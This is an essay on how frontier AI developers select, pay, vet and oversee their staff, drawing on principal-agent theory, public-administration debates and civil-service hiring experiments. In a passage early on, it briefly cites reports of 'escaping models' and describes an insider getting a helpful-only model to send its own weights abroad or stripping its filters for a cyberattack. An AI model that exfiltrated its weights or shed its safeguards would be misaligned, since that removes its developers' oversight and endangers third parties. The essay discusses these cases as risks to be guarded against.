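# Internal oversight and governance of staff at frontier AI developers

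## Why the conduct of AI developers' staff is a public question

Frontier AI developers are companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their internal oversight is how they choose the people who work on these systems, train them in norms, limit their access, monitor their work and check their decisions. Most companies oversee their staff in similar ways, and outsiders seldom care. They have more reason to care about oversight at AI developers, because what a few thousand employees do to an AI system can have effects outside the company.

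In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the risk from internal deployments to that of a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. A carmaker can wreck its own trucks on a closed track without affecting anyone else, but an AI model with a network connection can reach third parties long before it goes on sale. They have no contract with the developer, cannot inspect its work and cannot know which employee made which decision.

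This workforce is small, and much of it is new. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, compared with roughly 940 some 21 months earlier, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At least four in five of its employees had therefore worked there for less than two years.

### Who the staff are and what they can do

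A developer's staff are all the people, including contractors, who have inside access and build, test, secure or oversee its systems. Their jobs give them quite different opportunities for misconduct.

Researchers decide what a model learns from and which behaviour its training rewards, so a researcher can alter a model's conduct in ways that users would struggle to trace. Engineers build and run the computing systems, and some can access the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or logs. Security staff control access and read the logs, so a dishonest one is well placed to hide their own misconduct. Policy staff write the rules on what a model should refuse and help prepare what the company tells regulators, so they can soften a finding before anyone outside the company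 sees it.

To test models for dangerous abilities, safety staff often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. According to Transformer, a malicious insider with that kind of access could get a model to send its own weights to a foreign government, or could remove its safety filters and use it for a massive cyberattack.

Contractors have less access but some influence, because many of them rate a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) point out that models take on some of the values of these raters, who tend to be badly paid gig workers whose ethics are largely unknown.

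A single employee can also affect more than before. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's Claude models wrote 90% of code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Colleagues probably don't review that much more code as carefully as they used to.

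### The chain of delegation

Members of the public do not directly instruct the staff of AI developers. In a government ministry, authority runs roughly in a single line from voters to officials. In a company, it reaches the staff through the board from two sources. The owners elect the board, which appoints the executives who direct the staff. The public elects a legislature, which passes laws that bind the company. Everyday instructions come only from the owners' side, and the public's wishes reach the staff as legal limits, where a legislature has set any.

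At every link someone acts on someone else's behalf, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to pursue your aims when you (the principal) cannot see all they do or know. Hidden type is what the principal cannot observe about the agent's character, ability or loyalties. For example, a manager who interviews an engineer cannot see whether she would sell a model's weights to a buyer. Hidden action is what the agent does unobserved on the job, such as whether a tester ran every test or copied last month's results. Interviews and background checks are meant to reveal hidden type, while logs and audits are meant to reveal hidden action.

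The two overlap in practice because people change. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Skilled infiltrators may be missing from the count, since it includes only people who were caught. Even so, a clean check at hiring does not rule out later harm.

Oversight at the top is also loose. Mint found in Anthropic's prospectus that the seven founders jointly own one special share that controls 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that four of the seven can decide any ordinary issue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission, but the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The people who run Anthropic therefore largely control the votes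 meant to hold them accountable, and the staff, as shareholders, partly oversee themselves.

Staff also tend to know more than the people overseeing them, so a director who cannot judge a safety test has to take the tester's word for it. *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013) argues that in many real organisations the agents are the experts, and authority follows expertise. It credits the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon with the observation that authority flows upwards as well as downwards, and adds that some government bodies have mandates so vague that they have, in effect, no principal.

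Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls the public-law version of this the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and citizens to follow. He dates the American form of the problem to 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislatures could not keep up with the railroads. A century later, Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that outsiders cannot review a decision or punish anyone for it unless they understand the reasons for it and know who made it. He is writing about public agencies, which have to keep records and give reasons to a court, whereas a private developer has much less of an obligation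 to the public to do either.

### Six failures

Staff can fail the public in at least six ways. They can steal model weights, code or secrets for a rival, a foreign state or themselves. They can change a model, its training data or its safeguards without authorisation, for instance by adding a hidden instruction that makes the model favour one person. They can use the systems for private power, such as by running an unrestricted model against a political opponent. They can be careless, by skipping a test, exposing a password or approving code without reading it. They can fail to report a danger they know about. They can also obey an order to do harm, for example by keeping a bad test result from a regulator.

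Staff who steal, make unauthorised changes or pursue private power betray the firm, so it has its own reasons to stop them. But it may spend too little on this, because it counts its own losses and not everyone else's. Carelessness also costs the firm money when something breaks, but managers may have asked for the haste that caused it. Silence and obedience can serve the firm, at least for a while. Reports about OpenAI describe both alleged betrayal and pressure from above. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that US authorities charged an engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that executives told two employees who had warned about poor monitoring of tests that the tests must go ahead.

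Security specialists call part of this insider risk, the chance that a person with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They sort insiders by how deliberate they are, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when their betrayal began and how much access they have. They consider the most dangerous insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state.

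Their definition takes the organisation's point of view, because the organisation extends the trust. An engineer who follows a harmful order from her manager betrays nobody inside the company. A developer could therefore run a flawless insider-risk programme while its whole staff worked on something the public would never accept.

### A simple model

A little algebra helps to show which remedies bear on which failures. Suppose that a person refrains from misconduct when

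g ≤ pF + k

where g is the gain from the act, p the chance of detection, F the penalty that follows detection, and k the person's own moral cost, meaning the sum of money it would take to get past their conscience.

Suppose a rival offers an engineer $10 million for a copy of the weights. The chance of detection (p) is 0.3, and the penalty (F), counting lost pay, legal costs and the price she puts on prison, is $20 million. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which is $4 million less than the bribe. She turns the offer down if her scruples (k) are worth at least $4 million to her. If she has no scruples, the company has to raise p to 0.5 to bring the expected penalty to $10 million. Raising F to about $33 million could have the same effect, but courts set sentences, and there is a limit to how much a person can lose.

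Selection and socialisation (newcomers' adoption of an organisation's norms) affect k, while monitoring affects p, the detection rate. Up to a point, one can substitute for the other. With a k of $2 million, for example, a detection rate of 0.4 is enough. But the condition has to hold for everyone who can reach the weights, because one thief is enough to steal them. The person with the weakest conscience therefore matters more than the average person with access, which is a reason to keep the access list short.

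Pay also affects this calculation, because any unvested options an employee would forfeit on dismissal add to F, much as a bond would. International Business Times UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, of which holders could already exercise about $50.1 billion. The remaining $48 billion or so still depended on conditions. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, that remainder would come to roughly $9 million each. This average gives only a sense of scale, since the filing does not disclose the real distribution, which is surely very uneven.

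The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows their own chance of being caught, p, and careless people are mostly not calculating anything. The gain may be revenge or helping a cause instead of money. The weight of conscience, k, can also be negative. An employee who is convinced that the company is giving its AI model the wrong values may regard a secret change as a duty. Conscience then pushes the employee towards misconduct, so the risk of detection and the penalty have to outweigh that push as well as the gain.

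### When the order is the harm

Now suppose that the executives themselves want the harmful thing done. They tell the engineer to delete a worrying test result. The firm will not punish the act. It will punish a refusal, and the cost of refusing, r, is whatever she stands to lose by saying no: her job, her next promotion, her unvested shares, her standing with colleagues. She refuses only when

k > r

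The threat of detection and penalties does not deter staff from carrying out an improper order when the managers who gave it also run the monitoring. Closer monitoring may even make things worse, since it helps those managers spot staff who quietly disobey.

The same engineer's k of $4 million was just enough to make her turn down the bribe. If refusing to delete the file would cost her $9 million in unvested shares, she deletes it. Those shares helped deter her from acting against the company, but now they give her a reason to obey it. She would refuse if her k were above $9 million, or if the company brought r below $4 million, for example by letting people who refuse in good faith keep their shares. She would also refuse if she faced a 0.3 chance of a $20 million court penalty for deleting the file, because the expected $6 million plus her k comes to $10 million, more than the $9 million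 she would lose. The chance and size of the penalty are the same as in the theft example, but the company no longer controls them.

A person's k can also vary with the act and change with training. Training that stresses loyalty to the team probably makes people more uncomfortable about stealing from it, and may well make them less uncomfortable about going along with it. Silence works in much the same way as obedience. People speak up when keeping quiet troubles them more than the consequences of speaking, and the firm controls many of those consequences too.

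However, the firm does not set r entirely alone. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff hold more power over developers than their chief executives' fame suggests, because so few people can do the work. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though he adds that the number has grown. Standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year. A company has trouble punishing people it cannot replace, especially if many refuse together. The investor lists cases in which staff pushed back against military contracts and asked for stronger whistleblower protection.

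He concedes that no employee may be able to stop a release alone, that the leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. One of his own examples also shows that staff can have real power and use it against oversight. When a board dismissed the chief executive it was responsible for overseeing, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back.

### Friedrich and Finer

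Whether to rely on k or on p and F is an old question in public administration. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer stated it in its classic form in 1940 and 1941, when governments had taken on so much technical work that legislators could no longer follow it in detail.

Friedrich (1940), in *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility*, doubted that formal rules imposed from outside could steer an expert civil service. He relied instead on officials' inner sense of responsibility and the standards they share as members of a scientific community. He held that officials should answer for inaction as much as for wrong action, and that the public is entitled to hear what its permanent servants think on matters of vital importance. Of the six failures, his argument applies most directly to silence, which a rulebook does little to prevent.

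In *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, Finer replied to Friedrich that they agreed on most of the facts but that his own position was radically different. Friedrich had opened with the Munich Pact, the 1938 agreement that let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, presumably, Finer thought, to show that responsibility to Parliament does not work. Finer still insisted that officials had to answer to elected representatives, and he argued that a service that controlled only itself would probably end in administrative dictatorship. He also rejected the idea that answering to representatives made government worse, writing that responsibility contributes to efficiency in the long run.

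Later scholars have restated the contrast without settling it. Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, uses the two terms in the title for the two sides. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people hope to find in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets a forum call the official to account.

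Friedrich and Finer each had a good objection to the other's remedy. Friedrich's depends on the experts being right as well as sincere, and an engineer who secretly rewrites a model's values, believing this will benefit humanity, is a modern example of what worried Finer. Finer's remedy depends on a controller who understands the experts' work. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes how a perfectly rational but poorly informed principal can sometimes reward bad actions over good ones, in which case stronger accountability makes the agent serve the principal worse. For example, a board that can see release dates but cannot read test results might well promote a manager who met a deadline by skipping the tests.

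Most of a developer's mechanisms mix the two answers. Hiring, training and professional norms follow Friedrich, while access limits, logs, audits and penalties follow Finer. But the controller Finer had in mind was a parliament, which stood outside the civil service. The nearest controller inside a company is the executive team, so when executives give the harmful order, external control has to come from someone they cannot dismiss.

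## Hiring for competence and public spirit

A developer first influences how its staff behave by choosing whom to hire. Governments have long experience with this choice. For centuries ministers gave public jobs to relatives, friends and supporters, a practice called patronage. Reformers later began replacing it with merit selection, which means hiring and promoting people for their tested ability to do the job. They wanted officials who were more capable and more independent, since someone who owes her job to a minister's favour has a lot to lose by refusing him. If they were right, merit selection raises skill and lowers r, which is what a person loses by refusing an improper order.

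A highly skilled engineer who owes nothing to her boss may still care only about herself. An employer who wants to avoid this also has to select for public service motivation, the wish to benefit the public through one's work, which is much harder to observe than coding ability.

### Skill and loyalty

Most public employees in Brazil have to pass a competitive exam, but mayors can fill some posts without one. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) followed about two million local candidates and campaign donors through employment records from 1997 to 2014. They compared supporters of parties that narrowly won a mayoral election with supporters of parties that narrowly lost, because luck largely decides who wins a close race. Backing the winner raised a person's chance of holding a public job from 22.5% to 33%. Most of the effect came from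 jobs that didn't require an exam, and those who had supported the party most gained the most.

Colonnelli and colleagues conclude that the jobs were mostly rewards for support, rather than the result of mayors hiring people who shared their beliefs. Supporters who had recently switched parties gained about as much as long-standing loyalists, and supporters gained nothing in neighbouring towns that the same party governed. They also lost their jobs when the party lost power. The least competent supporters, measured by either schooling or earlier private-sector pay, benefited most. Other researchers found no significant drop in quality among ordinary party members, so the damage may be worst among candidates and donors, who have more to offer in return for a job.

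Personal ties can also change how people behave once they have the job. In *The costs of public sector patronage*, published by Microeconomic Insights, the economist Guo Xu summarises his study of the governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State in London could appoint whomever he liked. Governors who shared his ancestry, aristocratic rank or old school earned about 10% more, because they got the better-paid colonies. Governors served fixed six-year terms while ministers changed, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection to the minister. Governors raised 4% less revenue in the connected years, mainly because they granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite. Both gaps disappeared after a reform in 1930 limited the minister's discretion. A governor's ability can hardly have changed with each new minister,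 so it is more likely that he expected a friend in London to overlook more.

Exams are the classic remedy for patronage. The US Pendleton Act of 1883 is a good test of them because it required them only in customs districts with 50 or more employees. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compares those districts with smaller ones before and after the Act, using records from 1871 to 1893. The exams made new hires in the posts they covered 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work and 9 points more likely to have come from a profession. They also reduced two-year staff turnover by 27%, mostly because fewer people lost their jobs when the presidency changed party.

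The customs service did not get better at its main task, though. It may have improved in ways the records do not cover, such as clearing goods faster, but reformed districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent than before, and their costs did not fall. Part of the explanation is that the Act exempted top managers and posts below a certain salary, and the share of staff in those low-paid posts nearly doubled. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Moreira and Pérez describe this incomplete reach as key to why the reform only partly succeeded, and suggest that not changing how managers were appointed was a missed opportunity.

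An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. It might test its engineers rigorously but hire contractors through an agency with few checks, and let the chief executive hire friends into senior roles. The contractors would then do more and more of the work, because they are quicker to hire.

Moreira and Pérez note that countries that appoint officials on merit tend to have less corruption. When 520 experts rated the public services of 52 countries, a country that scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of professionalism had about a quarter of a standard deviation less perceived corruption, other things equal. Lower corruption was most closely tied to whether skill, rather than connections, decided who got a job. Formal exams, lifelong careers and competitive salaries made no clear difference. These ratings are experts' impressions, and experts may assume that a government with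 little corruption must hire well. But the link between merit recruitment and lower corruption remained after adjusting for how corrupt each country had been in 1996, which makes it less likely that this assumption explains the link.

Merit hiring can curb corruption even if merit recruits are no more honest than political appointees, as long as the two groups' careers depend on different people. In Marbella, Spain, a mayor replaced career officials with his own appointees in the 1990s, and a corruption network made hundreds of millions of euros. On the Swedish island of Gotland in 2009, a career official on the governor's staff exposed her decision to let an important businessman build on protected shoreline, and the governor had to resign. The official's future depended on professional standing, not on the governor staying in office.

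A company has no separate career ladder of this kind. The executives who hire an engineer on merit also set her pay and decide whether to promote her, so she still depends on them. Her limited independence comes mainly from the labour market and her reputation among other researchers. Merit selection helps because people with proven skills can find another job more easily. It helps policy and security staff less when their knowledge is specific to one company, and it helps contractors even less.

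### Pay and public spirit

Employers who want public-spirited staff often worry that high pay will attract the wrong people. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, set out when this should happen. Leaving out the cost of applying and later changes of luck, a person wants a public job when

w + m ≥ v

where w is the wage, m the value she puts on serving the public, and v what she could earn elsewhere.

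Suppose a laboratory offers a salary of $300,000. An engineer who could earn $400,000 elsewhere accepts only if the work's purpose is worth at least $100,000 a year to her. If the laboratory raises its offer to $400,000, engineers of the same ability will come even if they do not care about the purpose, which lowers average motivation at that level of ability. But the new offer also attracts engineers who could earn $500,000 elsewhere and who value the purpose at $100,000 a year or more. The effect of higher pay on the average motivation of those hired therefore depends on how ability and public spirit are correlated in the population and on which applicants the employer picks.

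Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in Mexico in 2011, when the federal government was recruiting community development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. At each of 106 recruitment sites, the advertised wage was randomly set at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants who had earned about 820 pesos more in their last job, scored better on an intelligence test, and scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation. However, the researchers found no effect on measured integrity, and applicants at the higher-paying sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year. The higher wage also raised the share of selected candidates who took the post from 43% to 58%.

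The Mexican results rest mostly on what applicants wrote about themselves. There is better evidence about conduct on the job from Zambia, where the government was turning informal village health work into a civil service post. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in 48 districts, half of which advertised the post with posters about building a career and half with posters about serving the community. The recruits all then got the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied rather than what the job offered.

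The career posters did attract applicants who were more able and less prosocial on average, but among the most talented applicants, prosociality was equally high in both groups. This fits the inequality above, because a very able person has better-paid options and applies only if she cares about the work. The selection panels weighted talent heavily, so they hired mainly from this top group. Health workers from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of underweight children under five fell by 25%. Panels that chose at random might have hired abler people who cared less.

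The main counterexample comes from Uganda. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what women expected to earn as village health promoters for BRAC, a development organisation. Higher expected earnings drew 36% more applicants but put off the most prosocial women, who would have stayed longer and performed better. Deserranno's explanation is that applicants took high earnings as a sign that the work would do less for the community.

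The Ugandan post was new, and Ashraf and colleagues note that it mixed commercial activity with health promotion. Applicants could reasonably wonder whether they would be helping their neighbours or selling to them, and the pay gave them a clue. Applicants in Mexico had little reason to doubt that a federal programme for poor municipalities was public work. The experiments also measured motive and chose among applicants in different ways. Changes in recruitment sometimes have little effect, as slides titled *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* report for an experiment with disease surveillance, in which community monitoring and financial incentives did matter.

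Two features of these experiments are worrying for frontier AI. Like the employer in the Ugandan experiment, an AI developer has an ambiguous purpose, because it sells a product and also says that it serves humanity. Applicants may well infer from very high pay that selling the product comes first. The Zambian result, meanwhile, depended on talented people giving something up to apply. At a company that pays more than almost anyone else, w exceeds v for most applicants, so they need no public spirit to want the job. Turning down a larger offer from a rival is some evidence of a researcher's motives, but the motive may be loyalty to friends or a belief that the share price will rise.

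### Who wants public power

Besides pay, some people are drawn to a job by the chance to help others, and some by the chance to enrich themselves. Asking people about their motives is not much use, so economists use games in which no one can prove that any single report is a lie. In one such game, a student rolls a die repeatedly in private and earns more for reporting higher numbers. A student who reports a six on 35 of 40 rolls is almost certainly lying, since an honest player would average about seven sixes.

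*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) found that students in India who cheated on a task of this kind were more likely to want government jobs, while students with prosocial preferences were less likely to want them. The task also predicted corrupt behaviour among government employees, so it measures more than willingness to take a researcher's money. More explicit measures of cheating and attitudes to corruption did not systematically predict who wanted a government job. Choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the average propensity for corruption.

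Among Danish students, by contrast, the honest ones were more likely to want a career in public service. The students guessed the outcome of a die roll and then said whether they had guessed right. Between 14% and 17% barely cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated practically all the time.

The most likely reason for the difference is what a public job offers in each country. If officials can collect bribes, the work appeals to people who would take them, but if they can't and private firms pay better, people who mainly want money go elsewhere. This is a guess based on only two countries, but it suggests that monitoring may affect who applies as well as what they do once hired. A developer known for loose control over its model weights would appeal more to people who hoped to sell them, and a developer whose staff could secretly use unrestricted models would appeal to people who want that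 power.

### Matching people to a mission

Many organisations try to solve the problem of motive by hiring people who already believe in the organisation's work. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* analyses why this can work in organisations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose staff often subscribe to a mission.

A stripped-down version of the argument needs only a worker and an employer. The worker chooses an effort e, which is also the chance that her project succeeds, and effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains V and pays her a bonus b, and she gets a private satisfaction worth m because she believes in the work. She works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings her, which gives

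e = b + m

The employer keeps V − b when the project succeeds, so it chooses b to maximise (V − b)(b + m). As long as m is no larger than V, the best bonus is

b = (V − m)/2

Suppose V is 0.8, with money scaled so that the probabilities fall between 0 and 1. A worker who does not care about the mission (m = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with an m of 0.4 gets half that bonus, 0.2, but puts in more effort because of belief in the mission, and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer's expected gain is 0.16 with the first worker and 0.36 with the second.

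Hiring for public spirit is especially useful where bonuses would distort the work. A company that pays safety testers for each test they complete will get many quick tests, and one that pays them for each flaw they find may get many reports of trivial flaws. A tester who wants the model to be safe needs neither bonus and will also look in places that no target covers.

But m depends on how well the worker's beliefs match the employer's mission and takes no account of the public, so an engineer can be perfectly matched to a company whose mission is bad for everyone else. Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation, because people who joined for one purpose will not work as hard for another. At an AI developer, staff who joined to make AI safe may resist when executives want to drop a safety commitment, but staff who joined because they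 think their company must reach powerful AI before a less careful rival does may, in good conscience, resist a delay that a regulator asks for.

Mission hiring therefore has mixed effects on k, the moral cost of misconduct. It probably raises k for stealing from a company whose purpose the engineer shares, but it may lower k for hiding a bad test result if she believes that publishing it would put someone worse in the lead.

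### Why expertise attracts zealots

People who care strongly about a mission also want a say in how the organisation carries it out. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, analyse a legislature that needs expert officials and rewards expertise with discretion, the freedom to make decisions. Some officials care about policy for its own sake (zealots) and some do not (slackers). Becoming an expert takes effort, and the expertise is useful only in that job.

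Suppose, for example, that the right policy depends on a fact that only an expert would know. If the legislature decides without knowing it, its expected loss is 9. If it leaves the decision to an expert official, she will get the facts right but shift the policy to her own preference. If her preference is 2 units from the legislature's and the loss equals the square of the distance, the legislature loses 4. Since 4 is less than 9, the legislature gives her the decision.

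If she does not become an expert, the legislature decides in ignorance and according to its own preferences. Her expected loss is then 13, with 9 from the ignorance and 4 from the difference in preferences. If she does become an expert, she gets exactly the policy she wants and loses nothing. A zealot will therefore study as long as the effort lowers her payoff by less than 13. A slacker doesn't care what the policy is, so discretion is worth nothing to him and he never studies, which means that only zealots become experts. But if her preference lay 4 units from the legislature's, the legislature would lose 16 by delegating and only 9 by deciding in ignorance, so it would keep the decision for itself. Knowing this, even a zealot would not study.

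Gailmard and Patty conclude that an expert bureaucracy comes "only at a cost of its politicization". Neutral competence, the ideal of an expert with no stake in the outcome, does not fit officials' incentives. They also find that job security and control over particular issues help keep policy-motivated experts in their jobs.

The model fits some jobs at an AI developer better than others. General machine learning skill commands high pay on the open market, so even a slacker has a strong reason to acquire it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this line of theory to wages and promotion standards, and found that the rules that separate slackers from zealots differ sharply depending on whether expertise has value in the private sector. Where a rival would pay well for an employee's expertise, money can motivate the employee to acquire it, as discretion does in the legislature's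 case.

Some of what staff learn at a developer has little value elsewhere. Someone may spend two years learning how one company's model reacts to changes in its training, or why a particular safeguard exists. When the job is writing a model's principles of conduct, the people most willing to do that are those who care intensely about how AI should behave. They may be the best people for the job, and the company may have no equally knowledgeable neutral candidates. But hiring them gives people with strong views the power to decide what a model values, and now and then one of them will feel entitled to act on those views in secret.

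A developer can respond by finding out what its experts think and giving decisions on a model's values to people who disagree with one another. The reasoning is the same as in the Swedish case, where an official whose interests differed from the governor's had no reason to keep quiet. Hiring only people without opinions wouldn't work, since they would make poor experts.

### How AI developers hire

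AI developers test applicants' skills and ask about their motives. OpenAI has told applicants to expect exercises such as paired coding and take-home projects, and Anthropic has asked people on its application forms why they want to work there. Interviewers at such companies also commonly ask about the company's mission. Like most technology companies, AI developers also take referrals from their staff.

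No public study tests whether these hiring methods select for public spirit, and the research on civil services and development programmes gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Work tests are the closest thing a developer has to a civil service exam. They are a sensible way to find skill, although take-home projects are weaker evidence of it now that AI models can complete many of them. Work tests measure almost nothing about honesty. Hanna and Wang found that hiring on ability alone would not have changed the average propensity for corruption, and there is no obvious reason why coding ability should be different.

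A mission interview at least covers motive, but candidates know what the interviewer wants to hear, and anyone who has read a few of the company's blog posts can explain why they care about safety. Interviewers are also likely to favour people from their own universities, online forums and social circles, who already use the right vocabulary. Dal Bó and colleagues had an easier task with their questionnaire, because they did not tell applicants whether the answers would count, and the jobs did not pay millions of dollars.

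Past conduct is probably better evidence of public spirit than stated belief. An interviewer could ask a former colleague what the candidate did when a deadline clashed with a test, or whether she had ever reported a mistake of her own. A candidate who once took a pay cut for work she thought useful has given stronger evidence than one who says she would. The most convincing sign may be that a person reported her last employer for wrongdoing, but a company that mainly wants loyalty will see this as a warning. Security vetting is no substitute for these checks, since it is mainly meant to find dangerous ties and weaknesses.

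Referrals are useful because a current employee may have worked with the candidate for years and seen how she behaves when nobody is checking. Xu similarly notes that patronage can in theory help a superior choose people he knows to be reliable, though in the Colonial Office it had the opposite effect. A developer can keep some of this information while reducing favouritism by letting employees recommend friends but not interview them, manage them or decide on their promotion.

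Growth makes it harder to hire for competence and public spirit. Anthropic has been adding about 200 people a month, so many of its interviewers will be new, and a long conversation about a candidate's motives easily becomes a formality. Motives may also change after hiring.

A developer could test whether its hiring methods work by copying the Zambian design. It would randomly vary whether its job advertisements stress pay or purpose, then compare over several years how often the recruits report their own errors, how carefully they review others' code, and whether they record tests that went badly. It would have to choose measures that staff cannot easily fake, and publish the result even if it was embarrassing.

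### Equity as a conflict of interest

Developers pay their staff partly in equity (shares or options to buy them). Where holdings are as large as those at Anthropic, almost everyone who works on safety has a personal stake in the company's share price.

Suppose a tester holds equity worth $9 million and finds a flaw that would delay a release. If the news would lower the share price by 5%, reporting it costs her $450,000, even if no manager punishes her. If she were willing to give up $4 million to keep a clear conscience, she would still report a serious danger. Her equity is more likely to sway her in small judgements, where the right choice is less clear, such as whether a borderline result is a failure or whether an odd response needs another week of tests. She can decide each of these in the company's favour without ever feeling that she has done anything wrong.

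The tester's colleagues share her bias, because her manager, the executive who approves the release and quite possibly the directors all gain from the same rise in the share price as she does. Asking more of them for an opinion does not remove the bias, since their errors are not independent and so are less likely to cancel out.

There are also serious arguments for high pay and equity. The Mexican experiment suggests that better pay attracts abler applicants without reducing their measured public service motivation, and a developer that paid civil service wages would lose most of its researchers to rivals within months. Employees who would forfeit equity on dismissal also have more to lose if they are caught stealing weights. And because shareholders lose money when a model leaks or causes a scandal, equity gives staff a reason to prevent both. But it gives them no such reason to prevent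 harm the company wouldn't pay for, such as damage to strangers that nobody traces back to it. The comparison of 52 countries also found that better-paid public services were not noticeably less corrupt.

Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 changed the conflict but did not remove it. Before a listing, staff can seldom sell their shares. Afterwards they can, once any waiting period is over, and a person who has sold most of her shares has less reason to protect the price. She may also be rich enough to refuse an order or resign without worrying about her mortgage, but the threat of losing future pay also deters her less from misconduct.

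Staff who keep their shares can now watch the price move every day. News of a failed safety test could move the price, so an employee who knows about the test and sells before the public hears may be breaking insider trading law. The company must also not mislead investors about important risks. That gives regulators and shareholders a legal means of holding executives to account that they lacked before, though the duty protects people who buy the shares rather than people the model might harm.

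A tester who has promised her equity to charity still has a conflict of interest. She no longer gains personally if the share price rises, but she can give more to the causes she cares about, and she may feel better about wanting the price to rise.

A more direct remedy is to pay the people who decide whether a model is safe to release mostly in cash, or to have them sell their shares before they take the job. Others who sit on a release decision could at least disclose what they hold. Some companies have instead tied equity to promises of silence on leaving, which deepens the conflict. Cash pay removes the threat of forfeiture as a deterrent, unless the company holds back part of the salary for some years. Whenever the shares rose, safety testers paid in cash would also see colleagues on product teams grow far richer than they did, and some of the best testers would probably ask for a transfer.

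## Background checks, clearances and foreign staff

Besides testing applicants' skills, employers vet them by checking their background and ties before, and sometimes after, giving them sensitive access. They want to know whether applicants are who they say they are, what they have done, and whether anyone has leverage over them. In June 2026 the US government offered to help AI developers with these checks. A week later it barred one developer's foreign employees from two of the company's most advanced models.

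### From the first check to the last

Vetting starts with easily confirmed facts. The employer checks the applicant's identity, immigration status, degrees and previous jobs, looks for a criminal record where the law allows, and compares her name with government lists of restricted people and organisations. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how developers could handle export rules, suggests that most staff need only the immigration status and restricted-list checks.

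The next step is to look for conflicts of interest and foreign ties. An investigator may ask about relatives abroad, debts, second jobs and investments in rivals. US arms export rules already list the foreign ties of concern: regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and lasting business or financial links. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security proposes using the US government's security clearance guidelines, which also cover financial vulnerability.

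A foreign tie can expose even a completely honest employee to coercion, so hiring people of better character doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an engineer turns down a bribe for the model weights, and the buyer then threatens her father, who lives under a hostile government. Handing over the weights would now protect her father, and no realistic salary or prison sentence will outweigh his safety.

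Deciding what access a person gets is separate from deciding whether to hire them, since someone who can't work on the model weights may be able to do another job at the company. The US government grades its posts by how much damage the holder could do, and investigates candidates for the higher grades more thoroughly. Just Security proposes that AI developers do the same. Staff who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would go through a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a stricter one. The manager who wants the post filled is the wrong person to decide on access, because they benefit from approving it and would bear little of the harm from a theft.

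Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written consent and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but an innocent applicant would have no way to point out that investigators had confused her with someone else.

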